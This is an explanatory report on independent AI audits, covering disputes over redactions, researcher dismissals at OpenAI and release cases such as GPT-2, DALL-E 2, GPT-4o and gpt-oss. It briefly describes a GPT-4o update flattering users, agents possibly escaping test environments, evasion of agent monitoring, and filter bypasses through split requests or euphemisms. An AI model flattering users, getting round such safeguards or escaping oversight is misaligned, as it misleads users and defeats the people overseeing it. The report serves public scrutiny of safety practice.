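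*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of 1 October that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the three published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs or being the source of a leak to The Information, which had reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra models.

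Their individual accounts, in the letter and in posts on X, differ considerably.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this verbally, not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing the relevant policies |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
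| Balesni | Putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests as a company | He kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

On 9 October OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals, saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

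Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three violated or described what each of them did. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, so its silence doesn't show that its case was weak. The researchers had just lost jobs they cared deeply about, and their letter is their own defence. Their account of Wang's email problem is specific enough to check, but only against records that OpenAI holds.

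In Korbak's case, OpenAI says the policies were clear, while the letter says that the investigation was without precedent and that staff were developing internal policies "in real time". Dated copies of the policies and the messages Korbak sent to METR would do much to resolve the dispute. An independent person could examine both without publishing them.

Both sides may also make the three cases sound more alike than they are in their summaries. If Wang's account of why she was dismissed is accurate, contact with METR wasn't the reason. OpenAI's phrase "sensitive information" covers both an accidental click on an email and months of work with outside organisations.

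### Staff who talk to evaluators

Whoever is right, the dismissals understandably worried people who rely on outside evaluators. An evaluator working inside a company depends on employees who can explain an unfamiliar log, notice that a file is missing or mention a test nobody has asked about. METR and Redwood Research stayed at OpenAI longer than planned because of questions that someone there had to answer.

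If employees don't know what they may share, their safest course is to answer only the exact question or send everything to the lawyers first. The evaluators would then learn less, even with the same contractual access as before. They might not notice, because they wouldn't know what helpful remarks frightened staff had held back.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and in November named it among its first four embedded assessors, along with Balesni's former organisation, Apollo.

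The second fear was more accurate. The three former OpenAI researchers had asked the company to keep Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access. The November terms fell well short of that promise, and researchers also complained to NPR about this. The October letter doesn't prove that the dismissals caused the shortfall, since a cautious company might have offered only limited access at first anyway.

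The September open letter on embedding evaluators asked companies not to retaliate over unwelcome findings. That condition should also protect employees who help evaluators in good faith, whatever the findings. It should still limit what employees may share, because companies have legitimate secrets, and some, such as the details of an unfixed security flaw, would be dangerous if leaked.

Korbak and colleagues more modestly asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The statement could list what staff may share freely, what needs approval and who must answer a request within a day or two. Evaluators should receive a copy before they begin, so they can tell whether an employee's refusal follows the rules or should be raised with the board.

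## What auditors may publish

Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests. Before relying on that figure, a reader would want to know which version the auditor tested, whether its filters were on, how long the testers had, how uncertain the figure is, and whether the company removed anything from the report.

### What belongs in an audit report

*Audit Cards* proposes a standard list of such details, which an auditor could publish separately or a company could include in its system card. It also scores 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, on how fully they cover each item, from 0 (no information) to 2 (thorough coverage).

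| Feature | What a reader should learn | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Which system they tested, for what purpose, and when the results will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The methods, and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, and their time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
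| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

On the card, auditors are also asked to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. Most of the 20 reports mentioned limitations, but eight stated none of their assumptions. None explained what change to the model would make the audit's results obsolete.

The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the audit was. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had checked it and explaining why. The low score for integrity is still worrying, because readers can't work out who chose an auditor. Only three reports gave any such details, mostly about people hired to attempt the tests for comparison with the model.

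The list has no separate entry for what a company removed. That was a small gap when most auditors saw little confidential material, but it is a serious one now that some of them work inside AI companies.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, summarises an outside evaluation by METR. Anyone filling in an audit card for that evaluation would have had to look in several places. METR's report was unclear about which version of GPT-5 METR had tested. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato said it was gpt-5-thinking, agreed that the report should have specified this, and pointed out that the system card was clearer.

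Sato also listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. METR had already stated that no redaction affected its conclusions, but readers shouldn't have to search a comment thread to find out what was redacted.

### Blocking, removing and correcting

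A company that sees an auditor's draft may have three different powers over it, and people arguing about "editorial control" often confuse them. For example, a draft might report that a chatbot's safeguards failed in 12 of 400 attempts and describe the method used to bypass them.

| Power | What the company does | What happens to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking publication | Forbids the auditor to publish the report | Learns nothing, perhaps not even that the audit took place |
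| Removing details | Cuts the description of the trick, or the failure count | Gets the conclusion with less evidence for it |
| Correcting errors | Shows that 3 of the 12 failures came from an old version | Gets a more accurate report |

Companies should have the chance to correct errors in an audit report, as long as the auditor decides whether to accept each correction. Removing details is sometimes justified, but it can come close to blocking publication. If the company removes the number of failures and forbids the auditor to say so, readers learn only that the testers found "some failures", which could mean 1 or 100.

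METR has published criticism of Anthropic's work. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research, and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. The published review is good evidence that Anthropic did not block criticism in that case.

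A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, so a report with no redactions may be no easier to check than one with several. In an updated review of the same section, METR (2026) noted that there were no specific redactions to comment on, but that the section relied heavily on Anthropic's summaries of internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

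### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. A month after that, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

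The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

The second measure would be reasonable for individual evaluators. It would do much more harm if applied to whole organisations, because there are so few of them. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and would have to choose one. Evaluators also take their own precautions against leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

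Having employees watch evaluators at work seems more harmful, because staff who are already unsure what they may tell an outsider would probably say less with a colleague listening.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts to reports as a way to protect confidential information. These responses partly confirmed the article's claim that the companies sought control over audits. A company with the power to approve a report can also block it, so Anthropic's newer evaluators may have less freedom than METR, which has worked with the company for longer.

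### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis under the October arrangement that gave METR's team employee-like access, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). It can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

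Mowshowitz quotes the terms on publication that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | No veto over risk analysis | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Removing details | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
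| What employees say | About 15 interviews for the November report | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof |
| Telling readers about cuts | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

The ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable is a useful protection, but it doesn't cover findings that are both unfavourable and confidential, which most of the important findings from inside a company will be.

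The rule about employees could cause more trouble. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, such as from a dated test log. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, and an auditor should look for the log anyway. But if the team skipped the test, there may be no log, and OpenAI holds most of the other records that could prove her right.

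If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. Reporting a refusal won't help much if Apollo can't reveal what the statement was about, because readers then can't tell a missed safety test from a trivial disagreement.

### METR's report on Anthropic's research

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best test so far of what an auditor can tell the public after seeing a company's secrets. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives enough detail to fill in most of an audit card.

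| Feature | METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Who | METR, with staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| What | Whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, and how much of the change was due to AI |
| How | Analysis of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, plus interviews |
| Access and resources | Internal data and staff, from 12 August to 29 October |
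| Integrity | No payment from Anthropic, but free use of its models, mostly for data analysis |
| Review | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%.

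Readers can check part of this against public evidence, mainly an index that combines models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

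A reader who relied only on the unredacted text would therefore still have good reason to think that progress had sped up, but could not be sure that it had doubled. The redactions matter more for judging whether progress will speed up further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers must take METR's conclusion almost entirely on trust, although it may be the most important one in the report.

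At the top of its report, METR warned that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other important redactions where they occurred in the text. According to METR, these descriptions cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

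METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that this evidence makes the case stronger, but it is probably best treated as a reason for METR's confidence, not as proof of an even faster pace.

### Did different redaction terms apply?

METR published a second document the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

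METR describes the same redaction terms for its research assessment as for its review of an official risk report. In both cases, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. Only the acceleration report includes a warning that most of the key evidence is missing.

That right is much broader than a power to redact "certain sensitive findings", because almost everything METR learned inside Anthropic was non-public. The work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new access, so the wording may come from an older agreement. Until Anthropic applies narrower terms to a published report, readers should assume that the company can remove any confidential evidence, but not METR's conclusions as a whole.

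Even under these broad terms, METR could correct the impression Anthropic's own report had given. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 was plausible.

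METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the problem, and Anthropic let METR publish the comparison.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

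Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had earlier given broader reasons for keeping safety information private, saying that some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used four criteria to judge redactions:

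1. What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Does the stated reason hold up?
3. Does the redaction strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. Does the missing material affect any important disagreement with the company's claims?

Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to the protection of intellectual property, and METR thought that this label was appropriate. Even if METR is right, that settles only the second question, because a figure can be a genuine trade secret and also be the main evidence that a model is dangerous.

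Security is a strong but often temporary reason for secrecy. If an auditor finds a way to evade the monitoring of a company's AI agents, publishing the method immediately would help attackers. Once the company has fixed the flaw, there is much less reason to hide it. Even before the fix, the auditor can usually report that the flaw exists and how serious it is.

Privacy justifies leaving out names and personal details, especially when an auditor has interviewed only about 15 people and colleagues could guess who said what. It rarely justifies removing a company-wide figure, such as the share of research tasks that AI performs.

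Trade secrets are the hardest case. A rival could save months of work by learning which training methods had worked, and Anthropic can fairly argue that this would speed up a race it wants to slow. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons business committee, takes Anthropic's reasoning as a sign that AI companies are putting competition ahead of public safety. Both may be partly right. Withholding the material serves Anthropic's commercial interest as well as its stated safety aim, so outsiders can't tell which of the two motivated a particular redaction. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. This gave it another reason to be careful about what investors and rivals could read.

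### Giving the full report to fewer people

A company could keep a report from its rivals and still give the complete version to its board, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. According to PulseAugur, METR has suggested sharing information on risk in tiers, with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries seeing more than the public.

Byrne's committee tried to put this into practice on 27 November, when it asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

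Byrne replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify hiding it from a committee that would keep it private. This seems right in principle. White warned in the letter that rivals could read the material, but sharing a copy in confidence would largely avoid that danger unless someone leaked it.

However, politicians may struggle to interpret data on training compute, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. The committee could instead appoint two or three specialists to read the report in a secure room. They could check whether each redaction fits the reason Anthropic gave and whether METR describes the missing evidence fairly, then publish their conclusions without revealing the redacted material. They wouldn't need to repeat METR's eleven weeks of work.

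Giving the full report only to the company's board would reassure the public much less. A board can act on a finding, and Transluce's complete report will go to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. But directors are responsible for the company's success, and outsiders could not tell whether the board had ignored a warning.

### Redactions that expire

Many AI secrets lose their value quickly. Knowing how much computing power went into a model from August 2026 would probably help a rival much less a year later, when both companies had trained several newer models. Anthropic could agree to publish such figures after 12 months unless it persuaded an independent reviewer to extend the redaction.

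How long a redaction lasts should depend on the reason for it. A redaction that hides a security flaw could end when the company fixes the flaw. One that covers a training method could last longer, since some methods might stay valuable for years. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon should never become public, and neither should the identity of an employee who spoke in confidence.

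Expiry would come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust a model at launch, but it would let researchers check old audits. Auditors who expected that check would have more reason to describe the evidence fairly, and companies would have more reason to avoid redactions that would later embarrass them.

### Saying that a redaction matters

A company loses almost nothing by giving an auditor the right to tell readers when missing evidence affects a conclusion, and METR already uses this right. Its statements vary enough between reviews to be informative. For GPT-5, METR said that no redaction affected its conclusions. In the *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies, it wrote that it had noted every case in which redacted information was important. The companies had approved which non-public evidence could appear in that report but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's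 first Frontier Risk Report*. In November 2026, METR said that more than half of the most informative evidence was missing.

Without these statements, the three reports might look equally well supported. Readers who see them know to rely less on the November report's conclusions about bottlenecks than on its benchmark estimate, which uses public evidence.

To be useful, an auditor's statement about redactions needs to be specific enough that readers know which conclusion to doubt and by how much. "Some redactions were important" is too vague. A better statement would be "Anthropic removed the data behind our view of bottlenecks, and without that data we would be much less confident." Auditors should be free to publish a statement this specific even when the company objects to its tone.

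Readers still have to trust the auditor's judgement of what matters. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR has been able to make the same comparison for METR's November report. If a second evaluator read both versions and disagreed about which redactions were important, readers would have information that neither METR nor Anthropic could provide alone.

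## How audit findings change a release

The company that built a model decides whether to launch, delay or change it, although some governments now have legal powers over that decision. An outside audit, even one published in full, therefore usually affects a release only if it persuades someone inside the company.

### From finding to decision

Suppose an outside tester discovers, a month before launch, that the invented chatbot writes malware when a user splits the request into five innocent-looking pieces. The discovery would normally affect the release in five steps:

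1. The tester reports the trick to the company, with the prompts, the model version and the date.
2. Staff reproduce it and judge how serious it is. They check whether the malware works, how easily a user would find the trick, and whether a criminal could get the same code elsewhere.
3. They compare the result with a threshold, such as a published promise that the chatbot refuses requests for malware.
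4. Someone with authority over the launch chooses a response.
5. The tester or someone else tries the trick again on the changed model.

| Response | What the company does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Postpones the launch until engineers have a fix | Rivals may launch first |
| Restrict | Launches only to customers it has vetted | Honest users lose access |
| Add a safeguard | Has a filter read the whole conversation, not just the latest message | The filter blocks some innocent requests |
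| Retrain | Teaches the model to recognise split requests | Other behaviour may change, so earlier tests need repeating |
| Disclose | Describes the weakness in the system card | Attackers can read it too |
| Accept | Launches the model unchanged | Users can go on making malware |

Accepting a known fault can be a responsible choice. Suppose a new filter would catch 95% of malicious requests and wrongly block 1% of innocent ones, and 1 request in 1,000 is malicious. Out of a million requests, the filter would block 950 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. A company might reasonably accept that many wrongly blocked requests to prevent help with biological weapons, but not to prevent clumsy phishing emails.

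A retest should vary the original trick, because sending the same five pieces again shows only whether the company's engineers blocked that exact sequence. Trying six pieces or another language would show whether the fix covers more than that one case, and a few hundred ordinary programming questions would show whether the chatbot now refuses legitimate requests.

Many findings never affect a release because the developer never receives them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) explain that researchers who find flaws lack legal protection and an established way to report them. Many therefore tell nobody, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research, and a centre that would pass each report to every company affected.

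Companies also want time to fix problems before auditors publish them. Constantin reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a delay. The delay protects users if the fix comes quickly, but if the model is already on sale and the fix is slow, customers keep using it without knowing about the fault.

### Findings without a threshold

Under safety frameworks, a company typically compares a model's risk with a threshold in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It first asks whether the model has a dangerous ability, and then whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. Companies call the risk that remains the residual risk.

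This procedure covers only the dangers that a company has chosen to list. Anthropic's framework covers only catastrophic risks, and the company handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Google DeepMind's framework covers severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Neither framework contains a threshold for an audit finding that a model suggests lower salaries to women. The company may still fix the model, but its framework doesn't require anyone to decide whether the salary gap is too large for a launch.

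A company can also remove a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). It planned to handle the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used the models. If an outside study had then shown that a new model was unusually persuasive, the framework would have had no threshold to apply to that finding. By May 2026, harmful manipulation had returned as a risk category in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

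The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises the leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and clear decision-making authority. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but readers can easily check this criticism against the frameworks. Without a numerical threshold, an auditor and a company can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

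### Who decides at three companies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Staff specialists, who draft a risk report | Staff, who assess the residual risk |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who oversees the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The framework names no particular body |
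| What an outside finding can do | Add evidence | Add published comments | Inform the company "where required or appropriate" |

Under these frameworks, an outside finding doesn't bind any of the three companies.

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation. Since leadership can overrule its own specialists, it can also overrule an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about the company's models.

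In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and said it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An accident prompted this costly delay. If an auditor had warned in June that OpenAI's agents could escape their test environment, the framework would not have required the company to stop.

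The framework's thresholds have consequences when OpenAI itself decides that a model has crossed one. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards. Three months later, AISI published its results from the Zero Energy range. Those results support OpenAI's judgement, but their publication came too late to influence it.

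Anthropic gives outside reviewers a more formal role. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. In April 2026, the company gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

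Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model above its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers comment on the company's reasoning and redactions, and can recommend ways to reduce risk. Anthropic can release the model without their agreement. It sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the executives have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

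The duty also applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. In November, METR questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below an early warning threshold, but no rule in Anthropic's policy gave METR's judgement precedence over the company's. That disagreement was not about a dangerous launch, but a future disagreement might be.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the least specific rules. Before a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels can go to outside users, an "appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify, must find the residual risk acceptable. Google (2026) says Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews safety assessments. An auditor with an urgent finding would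 have to work out which group to contact. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

### When rivals count

All three companies allow themselves to take competitors into account. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework revision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind may consider whether a similar model with weaker protections is already public. Anthropic may use the same kind of argument, but the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if that argument is a major reason for going ahead.

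Withholding a model protects few people if anyone can already download one that gives nearly as good instructions for phishing. But by the same reasoning, a company can defend releasing a model that an auditor has proved dangerous by saying that a rival's model is just as bad. If several companies reason this way, each can use the others' releases to justify its own.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. An auditor who convinced Anthropic that its protections were inadequate could have triggered a pause. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a more conditional promise to delay as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors in developing highly capable models.

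Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may be true, but it means the effect of an audit at Anthropic depends partly on what OpenAI and Google do. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

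### GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early case in which outside findings made a company more willing to publish a model. In February, OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), because it feared misuse. It published a version about a twelfth of that size, then larger ones in May and August, while four university groups studied the model.

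| Partner | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell University | Whether people believe text written by GPT-2 | Credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for the three largest versions, in order of size |
| Middlebury Institute | Use by extremists | Further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism |
| University of Texas at Austin | Detection | Studied how easily software could recognise the output of specially trained versions |
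| University of Oregon | Bias | Worked on ways to test the model for bias |

The full model scored 6.91, slightly higher than the 6.72 of the version already public. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model, which it did in November. It also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

This is a reasonable use of an uplift measurement, because it compares the next release with what people already had. But credibility was only one part of the danger. Middlebury's result suggested that extremists could adapt the model, a risk OpenAI accepted. For bias, the company relied on its own tests of gender, race and religion, which it acknowledged were not comprehensive. It published the results in a model card, a short document about a model's uses and faults. The bias findings changed what OpenAI told users, but seem to have had little effect on when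 it released the model.

Critics at the time called OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The dispute returned in March 2025, when OpenAI described its approach to the model as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked the company.

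Both sides had an interest in their version, since Brundage was defending a decision he had helped to make and OpenAI had a commercial reason to portray delay as a mistake. The lack of visible misuse by November 2019 doesn't settle the matter, because it could mean that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody noticed the misuse. GPT-2 looks weak beside later models, so the danger was probably small, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that in February. Waiting nine months was a way to find out, and its drawbacks seem fairly small.

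Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He feared a standard under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting. Middlebury's experiment would count for almost nothing under that standard, because it showed what extremists could do, not what they were doing.

### DALL-E 2

In early 2022 OpenAI asked outside experts to attack DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. They and OpenAI's staff found that it tended to show white men by default, to sexualise women and to repeat racial stereotypes. According to Wired, one tester tried eight prompts like "a man sitting in a prison cell" and got men of colour every time. Testers also got round the filters by describing something that looked like the forbidden thing, such as red liquid instead of blood.

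OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of users in April. It filtered prompts, banned violent and sexual images, and at first told users not to share realistic pictures of faces. Some of the outside testers had wanted the company to release the system without the ability to generate faces at all, but it chose the milder restriction.

OpenAI then relaxed the limits in stages. In June it let users share realistic faces. In July it introduced a technique that made pictures of people more varied when the prompt didn't specify race or gender, and began inviting a million people from its waiting list. It dropped the waiting list in September. OpenAI reported that after the July change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This retest by the company measured variety across images and didn't show whether prompts about prison still produced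 stereotypes.

Outside findings probably shaped these limits, though OpenAI might have started with a small preview anyway. The case also shows why a fix needs its own audit. OpenAI had removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and later found that this filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. The filter had made an existing bias worse, and OpenAI had to reweight the remaining images to correct it.

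### GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, although some of the company's own testers had doubts. This wasn't an outside audit, but OpenAI's account shows unusually clearly how it weighed a vague warning against favourable numbers.

OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence before launch. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff who had talked to it at length said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the measurements, and it decided to launch.

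OpenAI's user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because people often like flattery. Suppose a better chatbot would do well in such a trial 80% of the time and a sycophantic one 90% of the time. A good result would then be slight evidence that the chatbot was sycophantic. OpenAI couldn't use the ratings to dismiss the testers' unease, because the fault they had half noticed could raise those ratings.

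The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat deception, hallucination (making up facts), unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and user trials looked good. This is a substantial change to the rules for later releases, because OpenAI had mostly used tests of hallucination and deception to track progress. Adler's tests a few days later suggested that the repaired model still had problems, so adding a launch test did not guarantee that the fault was gone.

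### gpt-oss

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it had kept the weights. In August 2025 it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models, which it could not then withdraw, so any audit finding had to come before release to be useful.

OpenAI first retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks and to stop it from refusing. It found that even this version stayed below the "High" level in the company's framework. On biology it was slightly ahead of other open models, but OpenAI judged that the release would not greatly extend what people could already do with them.

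METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They received a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and could question its authors for an hour.

| Reviewers' recommendations | Made | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 12 | 9 |
| Other | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 11 |

OpenAI added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures, built a new test that the model could not have seen in training, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also explained its assumptions about attackers with little money.

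OpenAI published the three urgent recommendations it declined, with its reasons. The reviewers asked for broader tests of the software that helps a model carry out long tasks. OpenAI had tried its best version of that software on only some of the tests. The reviewers also wanted OpenAI to drop a biology test because of errors in it, but OpenAI checked the questions and found few. Finally, they advised comparing gpt-oss only with other open models. OpenAI kept closed models in the comparison because it thought they added information.

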